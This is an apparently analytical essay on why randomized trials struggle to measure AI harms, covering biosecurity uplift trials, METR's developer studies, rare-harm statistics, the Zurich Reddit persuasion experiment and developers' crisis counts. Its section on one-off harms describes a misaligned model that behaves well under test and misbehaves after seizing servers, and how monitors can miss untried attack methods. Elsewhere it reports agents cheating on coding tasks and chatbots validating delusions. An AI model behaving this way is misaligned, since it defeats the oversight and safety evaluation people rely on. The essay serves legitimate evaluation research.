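Control groups in chatbot trials are also hard to keep untreated, because someone denied one chatbot can open another on a phone, whereas an experimental drug is rarely available outside its trial. If a chatbot's true effect is 0.10 and 30 percent of the control group use another chatbot with the same effect, the measured difference between the groups will be only 0.07.

Users also become more skilled. The practitioner from the AI company expected a complete novice to gain little from AI, but thought the same person might succeed after six months of learning to use it. Another practitioner complained that people confuse how well users perform with AI now and how well they would perform after several more years of practice. Safety decisions often depend on that later performance, but a trial measures only current performance.

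Shifting comparisons can also hide a trend. As freely available models improve, each new release adds less to what the control group already has. Suppose a government tolerates an increase of 3 points in some risk, and each of five successive releases adds 2 points over the one before. Every release passes, although together they add 10 points.

### The Active Site trial

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes a trial by the research organization Active Site that tested whether AI helps novices with laboratory tasks relevant to biosecurity. For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, 153 people worked individually on the tasks. The researchers randomly assigned them to use either leading AI models and the internet or the internet alone. The researchers blocked AI tools on the control group's devices and network, and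 only 4 of the 76 controls reported using any.

Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2 percent) completed the core tasks, compared with 5 of the 76 without it (6.6 percent). With so few successes, the interval included everything from AI cutting the success rate by three-quarters to AI multiplying it by 2.6. In a later analysis that pooled results across tasks, AI made success on a typical task an estimated 1.4 times as likely, with an interval from 0.74 to 2.62. People with AI also tended to get further through the tasks.

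One of the researchers, writing for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, notes that companies launched four new frontier models while the trial was running. The paper came out six months after the trial ended. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues, 2025) reported results from a smaller pilot with ten people in December 2025. Its participants had used OpenAI's o1, which the company had replaced with o3 early that year.

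This delay weakens a reassuring result more than a worrying one. If a model gives novices substantial help, a more capable successor without better safeguards probably will too, but the successor to a model that gives them little help may still give them a lot. The Active Site trial found a smaller effect than many experts had expected, and its result is a useful baseline for later trials, but it cannot show that models released since then are safe.

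The trial may also have understated what skilled users could do with the same models. Everyone had four hours of training in using AI, yet 40 percent of those with access never uploaded an image, although doing so might have helped them find mistakes. But participants who used AI more, or had more previous experience with it, were not detectably more successful on the one task with enough successes to analyse. These comparisons are too imprecise to rule out a benefit from practice.

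### METR's trials of software developers

METR's trials concern productivity, but they show what can happen to any AI trial when people no longer want to work without the technology. In early 2025, 16 experienced open-source developers listed tasks they planned to do, and METR randomly assigned each task to allow or forbid AI. Tasks took longer when AI was allowed. METR (2026) reports on a second trial, which began in August 2025 with 10 of the original developers and 47 new ones.

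| Trial | Change in task time with AI | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Early 2025, original developers | +19% | +2% to +39% |
| Late 2025, returning developers | −18% | −38% to +9% |
| Late 2025, new developers | −4% | −15% to +9% |

In METR's data, AI tools went from slowing developers down to speeding them up in less than a year. METR thinks developers probably did become faster, but calls its new data very weak evidence of how much. Between 30 and 50 percent of developers said they had held back some tasks because they didn't want to risk having to do them without AI. One avoided submitting work that would take 2 hours with AI and 20 without it. Other developers refused to take part, perhaps partly because METR had cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50. Some participants ran several AI agents at once, which made it hard to record the time spent on any one task.

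A trial underestimates how much time AI saves if developers hold back tasks that AI would speed up. Suppose a developer has 100 tasks of equal length, and AI halves the time needed for 40 of them and makes no difference to the other 60. Using AI on all 100 reduces total time by 20 percent. If the developer withholds 20 of the tasks that benefit, AI helps with only 20 of the remaining 80, and the measured reduction is 12.5 percent.

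Trials that measure harm can have a similar problem. The deactivation experiment could not include anyone who refused to give up AI, and more people may refuse as AI becomes part of ordinary life.

METR is considering shorter and better-paid experiments, which might persuade more people to accept the rules, and giving everyone the same fixed tasks, which would stop developers from choosing what to submit. It is also considering assigning each developer to use AI for everything or nothing. Developers would then be less likely to withhold tasks, but fewer would take part and the estimates would be less precise. METR also plans to use observational data, questionnaires and tests of AI agents working alone.

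Questionnaire answers may also be inaccurate. In a METR (2026) survey, 349 technical workers estimated that AI had made their work 1.3 times as valuable in March 2025 and twice as valuable a year later. METR's original trial, which was under way in March 2025, found that AI slowed developers down. Both results could be right, since value differs from speed and the participants were different. But METR suspects that the survey estimates are too high. Its own staff, who knew about the earlier gap between perceived and measured speed, gave the lowest estimates.

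### How long a trial needs to last

A trial can mislead because the model it tested is out of date or because it ended too soon, and fixing one problem tends to worsen the other. A company can test its newest model for two weeks, or follow users for two years and learn about a model that few people still use. The table shows four invented examples of how a chatbot's effect on loneliness, measured in standard deviations, might change over time.

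| Pattern | Two weeks | Four weeks | One year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Immediate and constant | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Grows steadily | 0.025 | 0.05 | 0.65 |
| Halves every four weeks | 0.07 | 0.05 | Almost 0 |
| Begins after six months | 0 | 0 | 0.30 |

Researchers who measured loneliness only at four weeks could not distinguish the first three patterns. An extra measurement at two weeks would help, but they would need about 25,000 people for a margin of error of 0.025 if they did not use earlier scores. No measurement in the first month could reveal the fourth pattern.

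Effects change over time in different ways. The persuasive effect of AI conversations fell to about a seventh of its original size within months, and in the trial by Kirk and colleagues people's preference for warm chatbots shrank over 20 sessions. The effect on loneliness may instead grow, if account age in the deactivation experiment is a guide. Differences in behaviour can also widen. In *Evolving with AI* (2026), a study of software developers' activity logs, the number of characters typed rose by 587 a month among AI users and by 75 among non-users. If those trends continued, the gap would be 512 characters after one month and about 12,300 after two years. But nobody assigned the developers to use AI, so typing among those who chose it may already have been changing at a different rate.

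Observational studies can run longer because nobody has to be kept away from AI. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (2026) follows developers at one company for 28 months, from before most of them used AI until it wrote most of their code. Over such a long period, however, the tools improve and the users gain experience, so either could change the results.

A short trial can set an upper limit only on the harm that occurs during the trial. To set a limit on later harm, a company has to assume something about how the effect changes over time. In the trial by Kirk and colleagues, the interval for emotional health ended at 0.05 after four weeks. If harm could build up at a constant rate, the corresponding limit after a year would be 0.65, which is too high to be reassuring.

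### Freezing the model

The simplest way to deal with updates during a trial is to prevent them. The possible solutions that Paskov and colleagues collected from their interviews include companies guaranteeing researchers a fixed version for the length of a study and labeling every version clearly. The guarantee would have to cover the instructions, filters and tools around the model, because changing any of these can alter the treatment. Researchers can also keep an open model fixed themselves.

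Freezing the model makes it clear what a trial measured, but the result can still go out of date. It can also make a long trial less realistic, since ordinary users would have moved on to newer versions. A company that wants to know how a year of using its service affects people should probably let the model change as it does for everyone else, and record every update. Freezing is better for comparing two particular models.

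### Recruiting new participants continuously

The METR essay on the Active Site trial suggests a "continuous" trial, in which new people join as companies release new models. This could separate the effect of a newer model from the effect of longer use. For example, one group could join in January and another in May, each with its own randomly chosen controls. In June, both treatment groups would use the same model, so a difference in effect between them may come from how long each has used AI. Comparing the January group's results in February with the May group's in June would hold the length of use constant and change the model.

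Neither comparison is perfect. The January group spent its first months with older models, which may have left lasting effects, and people who join in May might already know more about AI. Recruiting everyone at once and randomizing their starting month would make the groups alike, but some people would start using a chatbot before their turn.

The design also needs many participants. Twelve monthly groups of 100 people would give an overall margin of error of about 0.11 standard deviations, but the margin for each month would be about 0.39. The trial would detect a sudden large change but not a gradual small one.

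### Using trials to calibrate cheaper tests

The same essay proposes running a thorough trial about twice a year and relying on quick automated tests for models released in between. The trials would show what a test score means for real users. Active Site's trial cost $1.9 million, comparable to the cost of developing a major biology benchmark. Adding another model would be fairly cheap once the participants were in place. Staffing is the larger obstacle, since the trial occupied four people for more than a year.

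The Active Site result shows why calibration is necessary. Before the trial, a leading model had outperformed 94 percent of virology experts on a written test in their own specialities, yet novices with AI gained little on the core tasks. The test was a poor guide to what novices could do with AI, even though it measured a real capability.

Researchers cannot tell from one trial how much an improvement in the test score adds to the real effect. With two trials they could draw a line, but a line fits any two points perfectly, and collecting four more points would take two years at two trials a year. Newer models might also score outside the range of earlier ones. Jang and colleagues add that companies have an incentive to train their models to do well on well-known tests, which could change the relationship between the score and the real effect. The approach also suits only releases that a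 company can reverse.

### Keeping a permanent holdout group

A company could withhold a feature from a small, randomly chosen share of its users for years. Comparing this holdout group with everyone else would show the feature's accumulated effect, including harms that appear slowly. Surveying 5,000 people in each group would measure the difference with a margin of error of about 0.04 standard deviations, as long as the people who replied were similar in both groups.

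The comparison would cover the feature's whole history, so it could not show which update caused the harm. It would also increasingly understate the feature's effect as holdouts found the same feature elsewhere. If half of them used a rival's version with the same effect, the measured difference would be half the true effect. Withholding a safety improvement for years would be hard to justify ethically, so the design suits optional features such as memory or a companion persona better than crisis support.

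A holdout group can also show how outcomes change over time for reasons unrelated to the feature. Parikh, Levin-Konigsberg and colleagues (2026), in *TEA-Time*, use this kind of information to carry a trial's result to a later date. In the simplest version of their method,

later effect = original effect × (later result of an anchor ÷ original result of the anchor)

The anchor can be another experiment that researchers ran at both times. If a journal-writing exercise reduced loneliness by 0.20 in January and 0.10 in July, researchers would halve a chatbot's January effect to predict its effect in July. The anchor can also be the average outcome in a single group, such as a holdout group. This version gives more precise estimates, but it assumes that an effect doesn't build up or fade with time since treatment began. Long trials are often meant to find out whether it does. In tests on an archive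 of more than 32,000 headline experiments, the single-group version was biased when this assumption failed.

Both versions assume that outcomes under different treatments change by the same factor over time. Parikh and colleagues show that without a link like this, the range of possible effects widens with time. If the average outcome under each treatment can drift by up to L per month, the range is at least 2LΔ wide after Δ months. With a drift of up to 0.02 standard deviations a month, it would be at least 0.48 standard deviations wide after a year. *Bounding Knowledge Decay From Agnostic Temporal Generalization* also derives bounds that grow with the age of a result.

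These methods predict the effect of the same treatment at a later date. A new model is a different treatment, so the methods can't predict its effect.

### Bounding the effect of an untested model

*Just Trial Once* (Chen and Oberst, 2025) addresses that problem for software that advises doctors. A hospital might have trial results for a program that warns of a disease such as sepsis and want to know whether an updated version would save more lives. For each kind of patient, Chen and Oberst check what the new version would do, look for a tested version that did the same thing, and use the outcomes of that version's patients.

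This requires four assumptions. The software must affect patients only through its output and its overall performance, which influences how far doctors trust it. For any given output, better performance must never make a patient worse off. There must be a neutral output, such as no alert, after which doctors act as they would without the software. Finally, the outcome must have a known minimum and maximum. If a trial includes at least two models, researchers can partly check the assumptions about performance and the neutral output by comparing patients for whom the models gave the same output.

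The paper's simulated example has four patient groups of equal size, here called A to D. The survival figures below follow from the example's assumptions and ignore sampling error.

| Model | Alerts for | Accuracy | Survival |
|---|---|---|---|
| No software (tested) | Nobody | Not applicable | 30% |
| Model 1 (tested) | B | 42.5% | 44% |
| Model 2 (tested) | C and D | 37.5% | 57% |
| Model 3 (untested) | B, C and D | 47.5% | Between 70% and 83% |
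| Model 4 (untested) | A and B | 62.5% | Between 36% and 63% |

Model 3 is certain to beat every tested model, because the trial included alerts for every group that Model 3 would alert. Model 4 is the most accurate, but nobody in group A received an alert during the trial, so the method allows for any result from alerting that group, from saving everyone to saving nobody. Group A is a quarter of all patients, so this alone makes the range of Model 4's possible survival rates 25 percentage points wide. In the simulation, the true survival rate is 48 percent with Model 4 and 71 percent with Model 3, so a hospital that chose the most accurate model would lose many more patients.

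The range is therefore at least as wide as the share of cases with an untested output multiplied by the full range of the outcome. Suppose an updated chatbot behaves exactly like the tested one in 97 percent of conversations, and in the other 3 percent, the tested chatbot's outputs were almost never followed by some yes-or-no harm. The update could increase the rate of that harm by nearly 3 percentage points. If the largest tolerable increase were 1 point, the method could not show that the update was safe.

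The problem is much worse for most chatbots, because a new model rarely gives exactly the same reply as an old one. Almost every case is therefore untested, and the range covers nearly every possible outcome. Researchers could sort replies into categories, but they would have to assume that all replies in a category have the same effect. A conversation also contains many replies, each of which influences what the user writes next.

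The assumption about performance is doubtful for some harms too. A doctor who trusts an accurate alert will probably treat the patient sooner, but someone who trusts an accurate chatbot may become more dependent on it, even when a less accurate one would have given the same reply.

The method is more promising for simple components with few outputs, such as a filter that decides when a companion app should refer a distressed user to a counsellor. Chen and Oberst recommend testing several models that behave differently. The app's maker could randomly assign some users to a filter that refers people at the first sign of distress and others to one that waits for stronger signs. If the maker later chose a threshold between the two, the trial would already include users who had received the same decision the new filter would have made.

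## Harms too rare or too grave for a trial

A filter that refers distressed users to counsellors is meant to prevent harms that few trials would record. Suicide and psychosis are rare over a few weeks, and researchers can't ethically provoke them. A chatbot could therefore badly hurt a small number of people while the average results of its trials remained reassuring.

### How an average hides a few severe cases

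Suppose a chatbot makes 999 of every 1,000 users slightly less lonely, by 0.02 standard deviations, and makes the remaining user lonelier by 3 standard deviations. The average effect is 0.999 × (−0.02) + 0.001 × 3, or about −0.017, a slight reduction in loneliness. If 500 people in a trial use the chatbot, there is a 61 percent chance that none of them is badly affected. One badly affected person would raise the group's average by only 0.006, too little to detect in a trial with a margin of error of 0.12.

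If the average harm is no larger than d, a share d ÷ s of users could still suffer a harm of size s, and the share could be larger if other users benefit. In the trial by Kirk and colleagues, the interval for emotional health extended to a loss of 0.05 standard deviations, so one user in 20 could have lost a full standard deviation. The trial found a minority who seemed to be becoming dependent, and the combination of a warm model and emotional topics produced about one extra case for every 11 people. These cases come from patterns in the participants' own ratings, not clinical diagnoses.

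A few extreme effects can also mislead the usual significance tests. Deaton and Cartwright simulated trials in a population where the average effect was zero but a few people had very large positive effects. The tests should have wrongly detected an average effect in 5 percent of trials, but they did so in 14 percent of trials with 50 people and 6 percent of those with 1,000. The extra errors arose when chance put someone with an extreme effect in the control group. If the extreme effects are harms, the person the chatbot would have severely harmed never uses it, the others do slightly better with it, and the chatbot appears to have a statistically significant benefit.

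Analysts can reduce this distortion by dropping outliers or transforming the scores, but Deaton and Cartwright object that the outliers may be what "make or break the program". *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025), the original report of the trial that used word games as its comparison, compared participants' ranks because their scores were not normally distributed. In a rank test, someone who becomes desperately lonely counts little more than someone who ends up slightly lonelier than everyone else.

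Counting severe cases directly is better. Researchers can compare the share of each group whose scores pass a clinical threshold, and random assignment makes that comparison fair. But the comparison shows only the net change, because a chatbot might push some people over the threshold and bring others back under it.

### What a trial with no severe cases can rule out

Suppose none of the 981 people in the trial by Fang and colleagues had a psychotic episode during its four weeks. If each user has a probability p of such an episode in that time, the probability of seeing none among n people is (1 − p)<sup>n</sup>. The 95 percent upper bound is the value of p that makes this probability 5 percent:

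(1 − p)<sup>n</sup> = 0.05, so p ≈ −ln(0.05) ÷ n ≈ 3 ÷ n

Statisticians call this the rule of three. For 981 people the bound is about 0.31 percent. OpenAI put its weekly users at 1.2 billion in *DevDay 2026 Recap* (September 2026), so a harm within that bound could affect up to about 3.7 million of them.

| People observed with no cases | Upper bound on the rate | Cases allowed among 1.2 billion users |
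|---|---|---|
| 981 | 1 in 327 | 3.7 million |
| 10,000 | 1 in 3,333 | 360,000 |
| 1,000,000 | 1 in 333,333 | 3,600 |

This calculation assumes that the participants are a random sample of users, that one person's episode doesn't affect another's risk, and that researchers notice every case. The first assumption is clearly false. Participants spent an average of 5.3 minutes a day with the chatbot, and the heaviest user averaged less than 28, so the trial provides no evidence about people who chat for hours. The third is doubtful, because someone who had a breakdown might have dropped out and so not been among the final 981 participants.

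The bound also includes episodes that would have happened without a chatbot. The excess caused by AI could be anywhere below the bound, and estimating it requires a comparison group, which this trial lacked.

*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (2025) covers 39,849 patient visits in Kenya, some with an AI tool and some without, and found no patient safety report that described the tool's advice as actively causing harm. If half the visits used the tool, the rule of three gives an upper bound on the rate of such harm of about 1 in 6,600 visits. But this bound holds only if staff recognized and reported every such harm. *First, do NOHARM* (2025) similarly notes that experts who review samples of AI advice can judge the cases they read but can't systematically detect failures that are rare and severe.

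### How many people a comparison would need

Suppose 1 person in 10,000 normally has a given crisis during a trial, and a chatbot raises the rate to 2 in 10,000. Among 1.2 billion users, that would mean 120,000 more people in crisis. With n people in each group, we expect n/10,000 cases without the chatbot and 2n/10,000 with it. For rare, independent events, the variance of a count is about equal to its expected value, so the standard error of the difference between the groups is √(3n/10,000).

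To have an 80 percent chance of a significant result in a two-sided test at the 5 percent level, the expected difference must be 2.8 standard errors. Of these, 1.96 are needed to reach significance, and the other 0.84 ensure that four trials in five get there. So

n/10,000 = 2.8 × √(3n/10,000)

which gives n/10,000 = 2.8² × 3 = 23.5, or about 235,000 people in each group. The trial would expect roughly 24 cases in one group and 47 in the other.

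That figure holds only if everyone follows their assignment, nobody drops out and researchers record every case. If 30 percent of the control group used another chatbot with the same effect, the trial would need about 529,000 people in each group. *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (2025) reports that participants in the 981-person trial received $100 each. At that rate, paying 470,000 people would cost $47 million. A chatbot's maker could randomize a feature among that many users for very little money, but would then have to find out which of them were hospitalized.

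### When a null result supports safety

In an ordinary significance test, researchers assume no effect and look for data that contradict the assumption. Imprecise data rarely do, so a harmful product can easily pass a small trial. An equivalence test reverses the burden of proof. Researchers choose a margin δ before the experiment, assume the effect is at least that large in one direction or the other, and look for data that contradict this assumption.

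*Equivalence testing and run-count design for stochastic machine-learning experiments* (2026) explains the standard method, which combines two one-sided tests, one against +δ and one against −δ. An effect passes both at the 5 percent level exactly when its 90 percent confidence interval lies between the two margins. A safety claim needs only the test for excess harm, because an unexpected benefit doesn't make a product less safe. This is called a non-inferiority test, and a product passes if the upper end of its confidence interval for harm is below d.

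Here are four invented results for loneliness, with d fixed in advance at 0.05 standard deviations.

| Interval for the increase | Differs from zero? | Supports the safety claim? |
|---|---|---|
| −0.20 to +0.20 | No | No |
| −0.03 to +0.03 | No | Yes |
| +0.01 to +0.04 | Yes | Yes |
| +0.01 to +0.19 | Yes | No |

The first two results are null, but only the second is evidence of safety. In the third, the chatbot makes people lonelier, but by a tolerable amount. Very large studies often produce results like this. *Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (2026), a study of language models with more than 11,000 paired trials, tests for equivalence partly because even a trivial effect would differ significantly from zero in a sample that size.

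Researchers have to fix the margin before they see the data, because afterwards they can always find one that the interval excludes. *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (2026) calculates margins from its own data, but calls them exclusion bounds and does not treat them as proof of equivalence. An exclusion bound is useful, but someone still has to argue that an effect just inside it would be acceptable.

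At least one trial of an AI system in use set a margin of harm beforehand. Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026), in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity*, randomly assigned 105,934 Swedish women to breast screening with AI support or to the standard reading without AI. They counted interval cancers, which screening misses and which are found before the next round or within two years, and set the margin at a 20 percent increase. The rate was 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without it, a ratio of 0.88, with a confidence interval from 0.65 to 1.18. The difference was not significant, but the interval excluded a 20 percent increase, so this null result supports a safety claim. The upper limit was only just below the margin, even with more than 100,000 women and an outcome about 18 times as common as the 1-in-10,000 crisis.

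Trials of loneliness and dependence do not seem to have adopted this practice. The preregistered questions for the 981-person trial are whether the groups will have "different levels" of loneliness and dependence, and they include no margin. The interval that Kirk and colleagues obtained would pass a test with a margin of 0.05 standard deviations, but anyone who chose that margin now would already know the result.

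Rare harms would be hard to study even if researchers set a margin, the largest increase in harm they would accept. Even if a chatbot were harmless, they would need about 157,000 people in each group for an 80 percent chance of ruling out an increase in the rate of harm from 1 to 2 per 10,000 people.

### People whom researchers cannot expose

Researchers may offer people in distress an app they expect to help, as Angelucci and colleagues did in Mexico, but they must not assign suicidal people to a chatbot they suspect of making things worse. Instead, they usually ask people who chose to use a chatbot about their experience. *I Just Don't Want to Be a Burden* (2026) surveyed American adults with recent mental health problems, including suicidal thoughts, who had turned to chatbots for emotional support in the past year. Such people can describe what happened to them, but not what would have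 happened without the chatbot.

When distressed people do take part in a trial, researchers have to protect them, which changes what the trial measures. In *Generative Experiences for Digital Mental Health Interventions* (2026), a trial of AI support for stress, participants received crisis-line numbers. The researchers used automated moderation, reviewed messages by hand every day and had a plan for anyone at risk. They flagged nobody. These precautions were right, but a commercial chatbot may have no one reading the conversations the same day.

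Minors are usually missing from these trials, though accounts of harm include them. *Delusions and Harms Associated With AI Chatbot Use* (Morrin, Soundararajan and colleagues, 2026) analysed 185 reports of mental health harm, 13 of which concerned people under 18.

A company could still randomize improvements, such as a more sensitive crisis filter, because nobody would be less protected than before. That trial would measure the effect of the filter, but not of the chatbot.

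Demanding a trial can be unethical when other evidence is already strong. Deaton and Cartwright describe a machine that adds oxygen to the blood of newborns with failing lungs. In early use, it cut deaths from 80 to 20 percent. Its inventors still felt obliged to run a randomized trial, in which 11 babies got the machine and lived, and one got conventional care and died. Doctors then ran another trial, in which four of the ten babies without the machine died and none of the nine with it did.

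### The Reddit experiment

The dispute over a University of Zurich experiment was about consent. From November 2024 to March 2025, researchers used AI-run accounts to reply to 1,061 posts on r/ChangeMyView, without telling anyone. On this Reddit forum, which has almost 4 million members, people post opinions and award a "delta" to anyone who changes their mind. In their abstract, *Can AI Change Your View?* (2025), the researchers argue that earlier persuasion studies were artificial because they used paid participants who knew that researchers were watching.

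Researchers randomly assigned posts to three kinds of AI reply. Personalized replies, which used details inferred from the poster's history, earned deltas 18 percent of the time, compared with 17 percent for generic replies and 9 percent for replies in the style of the forum. Human comments had earned deltas about 3 percent of the time.

The comparison with humans, which attracted the most attention, was not randomized. People on the forum choose which posts to answer, while the researchers selected posts that an AI could answer without recent knowledge. The researchers also published only the best of 16 drafts and excluded posts whose authors later deleted them, which removed 55 percent of the sample. The experiment had the realism of a natural field experiment, but the AI's threefold to sixfold advantage over humans comes from an observational comparison.

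In an email quoted by MRC Free Speech America (2025), the researchers apologized for breaking the forum's rule against AI comments but called the study crucial because the topic was important to society. They wrote in their abstract that the university's ethics committee had approved the study and that a researcher checked every comment for harmful or unethical content.

The forum's moderators were unconvinced, partly because of the posts that had passed that check. They told Retraction Watch, for *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025), that the accounts had falsely claimed to be a black man and a sexual assault survivor. They also pointed out that OpenAI had studied persuasion without unwitting subjects, by using a downloaded copy of the forum's posts. Reddit's chief legal officer called the experiment "deeply wrong on both a moral and legal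 level", according to Live Science's *AI researchers ran a secret experiment on Reddit users*.

The ethics approval was also a limited safeguard. The university told 404 Media that its ethics committee had warned that the study would be "exceptionally challenging" and had recommended changes, but that the committee's decisions were not legally binding (*Reddit Issuing Formal Legal Demands Against Researchers Who Conducted Secret AI Experiment*). The researchers decided not to publish the results, and the university promised stricter reviews that would involve online communities beforehand.

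The researchers were right that a downloaded archive can't show whether a live poster would change her mind. But they didn't need false identities to randomize replies, and consent does not always make an experiment unrealistic. Participants in Agarwal and Sen's search experiment had agreed to be studied, yet hardly any noticed a change. Open recruitment also lets researchers screen out minors and people in crisis, which is nearly impossible when they reply to anonymous strangers. *A Case For Ethical and Transparent Research Experiments in the Public Interest*, by Gilbert, Zimmer and Matias, similarly calls this experiment unethical but defends public-interest experiments in general.

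### Watching for harm after release

Medicine has long had to deal with harms that early trials miss. Merck began selling the painkiller rofecoxib in 1999. A trial published the next year found that patients taking it had more heart attacks than those taking naproxen, another painkiller, but Merck argued that naproxen was protecting the heart. The company withdrew rofecoxib in 2004, after a longer trial found about twice as many heart attacks and strokes as with a placebo. Researchers also examined the records of about 1.4 million patients in a Californian health plan and found that serious heart disease was more common among people taking rofecoxib than among those taking a similar drug.

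A doctor who saw one heart attack had little reason to blame a painkiller, because heart attacks are common. The health plan could detect a pattern because it held both prescriptions and diagnoses for the same people. Chatbot companies know who uses their products and hospitals know who falls ill, but usually nobody links their records. Even if the records were linked, heavy users might differ from other people in ways the records don't show.

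**Developers' own counts** cover far more people than any trial. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates that in a given week 0.07 percent of users show possible signs of psychosis or mania, and 0.15 percent have conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. At those rates, 1.2 billion users would include 840,000 people in the first group and 1.8 million in the second.

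OpenAI warns that small changes in measurement can greatly affect estimates of how many users are in crisis. For example, if 500 of every million users were in crisis, a detector might catch 400 of them and wrongly flag 0.1 percent of everyone else, or about 1,000 people. The company would report a rate of 0.14 percent, nearly three times the true rate of 0.05 percent, and more than two-thirds of the people it counted would not be in crisis. Clinicians may not be able to settle the doubtful cases, since those who rated ChatGPT's responses for OpenAI agreed only 71 to 77 percent of the time.

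The counts also provide no evidence about cause. Many of these people were probably in crisis before they opened ChatGPT, and some may have felt better afterwards. OpenAI reports that an update cut undesirable responses by 65 to 80 percent, but that figure doesn't measure what happened to users.

Case reports describe outcomes that a company may never see. Morrin and colleagues studied 185 reports that a support group had collected through its website, about half from the people affected and half from relatives, friends or partners. Clinicians judged that 102 of the reports described delusions, and that the chatbot had validated the person's beliefs in 50 of those. Four reports described deaths by suicide.

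The people who filled in the form already blamed a chatbot, and nobody verified their accounts. Nobody knows how many similar cases went unreported, so we can't calculate a rate either. Morrin and colleagues therefore call their findings preliminary signal detection. In most reports that gave a date, the harm began in mid-2025, soon after OpenAI's sycophantic update. The update may have contributed, but ChatGPT was also gaining users, and people may be more likely to report recent events.

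Case reports are still useful for deciding what to test. Validating delusions is a specific fault that developers can look for in simulated conversations. Among the 64 reports that gave a length of use, the median was 12 months, which suggests that a four-week trial could miss much of this harm.

Researchers use **target trial emulation** to try to recover a comparison group from observational data. They describe the trial they would like to run, including who could join and when follow-up would begin, then imitate it with existing data and adjust for differences between people who did and did not choose the treatment. Perlis, Gunning and colleagues did this in *Emulated trial of artificial intelligence use and subsequent depressive outcomes* (2026), using surveys of American adults from June 2024 to January 2025. People who used AI at least several times a week scored 0.18 points lower on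 a 27-point depression scale at follow-up than people who used it less, and the interval for that difference ran from −0.94 to +0.59.

An earlier survey by the same team found worse results for AI users. According to Scimex's *Is AI use linked to depression?*, daily users had 30 percent higher odds of at least moderate depression. That survey measured use and depression at the same time, so depression may have led people to use AI more, rather than the reverse. The emulation reduces this problem by following people over time, but it can adjust only for differences the survey recorded.

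Its larger weakness is that only 3,109 of 19,099 people returned for the follow-up. If people who became severely depressed were less likely to return, the study could miss the harm. People who had already stopped using AI because it harmed them would also count as infrequent users. If frequent users returned at the average rate, about 470 of them did, and probably none had a harm that affects 1 user in 1,000. Perlis and colleagues accept that they can't exclude substantial effects in a very small group.

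### Harms that happen only once

Surveillance works when the first cases give enough warning to prevent later ones. It helps much less with an AI system that escapes its developer's control or helps someone start a pandemic. Such an event would also hurt people who had never used the system, so there would be no untreated group. And because there is only one world to observe, researchers could not repeat the event to estimate an average effect.

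A misaligned model, meaning one that pursues goals its developers did not intend, might behave well whenever it recognizes a test. By the rule of three, a million tests without an incident would give an upper bound of 3 in a million on the incident rate, but only if later situations resemble the tests. If the model would misbehave only after gaining control of a company's servers, a million ordinary conversations would provide no evidence about that risk. Even a valid bound would allow 3,000 incidents in a billion tasks, and a single incident might cause grave harm.

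Randomized trials can still test individual steps in an argument about catastrophe. According to the Zurich abstract, the AI's high ranking among the forum's users approaches thresholds that experts associate with existential risk. At most, the ranking supports the premise that AI can be very persuasive. Active Site's laboratory trial likewise tested whether AI helps novices with biology, which is only one of the things an attacker would need.

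A simple way to separate the steps is

risk = P(attempt) × P(safeguards fail, given an attempt)

where an attempt is an action by the model that would cause a catastrophe if nothing stopped it. Researchers can run repeated experiments on the second factor. If testers plant 300 harmful actions and a monitor catches all of them, the rule of three puts its failure rate at no more than 1 percent. This assumes that real attempts would look like the planted ones, and a capable model might find a method that the testers had not imagined.

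The first factor is harder to estimate. Researchers can study how developers trained the model, examine its internal workings and test it in simulations. They can run a simulation thousands of times, but the resulting rate applies only to situations someone thought to simulate. Vaid's networks of AI agents, for example, cheated often on one programming problem and never on another.

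## What trial results can justify in policy

Companies and governments make specific decisions about AI systems, such as which of two chatbot versions to choose, what default to set, or whether a 15-year-old may use the chatbot. They seldom have to decide whether a system is safe in general. Each specific decision requires a narrower claim, and trials can support some of these claims much better than others.

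### Seven decisions

| Decision | Claim it needs | What can supply it |
|---|---|---|
| Choose between two designs | Design A causes less of a named harm than design B among current users | A trial alone, if the harm is common and appears quickly |
| Change a default | Users do better under the new default, counting those who switch back | A trial alone for the first weeks, with other evidence for later effects |
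| Add a warning | The warning reduces the harm and does little harm of its own | Usually a trial with other evidence, because most trials measure a surrogate |
| Limit access by age | Young people would be better off with whatever they did instead | A trial with other evidence, because most trials leave out minors |
| Approve a release | This version raises each named harm by no more than d at the planned scale | A trial with other evidence |
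| Declare a product safe | No version will seriously harm any user over any period | No trial |
| Pass a general law | The rule does more good than harm across many products | A trial with other evidence for the facts, no trial for how to weigh them |

A company choosing between two designs can randomly assign its own users to one or the other, so the trial involves the same people, product and alternative as the decision. The main danger is measuring the wrong outcome, as OpenAI did when it launched its sycophantic update on the basis of favourable ratings.

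Trials are also well suited to testing defaults. Some users will switch back, but they could do the same after launch, so an intention-to-treat analysis correctly includes them. But a default can affect new and established users differently. In the experiment on X, turning the algorithmic feed on changed political opinions, and turning it off did not change them back. An order to make the chronological feed the default might therefore affect the opinions of people who join X later but have little effect on those of existing users.

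Nobody can show that a product is safe without qualification. Drug makers don't try to, because regulators approve a drug for a particular condition, dose and group of patients. A chatbot's maker could similarly publish a label that names the version, users, period and harms its tests covered.

### Who has to prove what

Some politicians and investors want strong evidence of harm before governments restrict AI, and *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) collects examples. California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed SB 1047, a bill on the risks of advanced models, and called for rules based on empirical evidence. The investor Martin Casado wants to keep existing rules until researchers understand AI's marginal risk, the risk it adds to that of existing computer systems.

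There is a good case for waiting to regulate. People who ask about marginal risk are asking for a comparison condition, which any claim about harm needs. Rules can also hurt people. A strict law on mental health chatbots might have kept the therapy app in the Mexican trial from the women it helped, who had few other ways of getting care. Early findings don't always last, either. METR's estimates for software developers went from a slowdown to a probable speed-up in less than a year.

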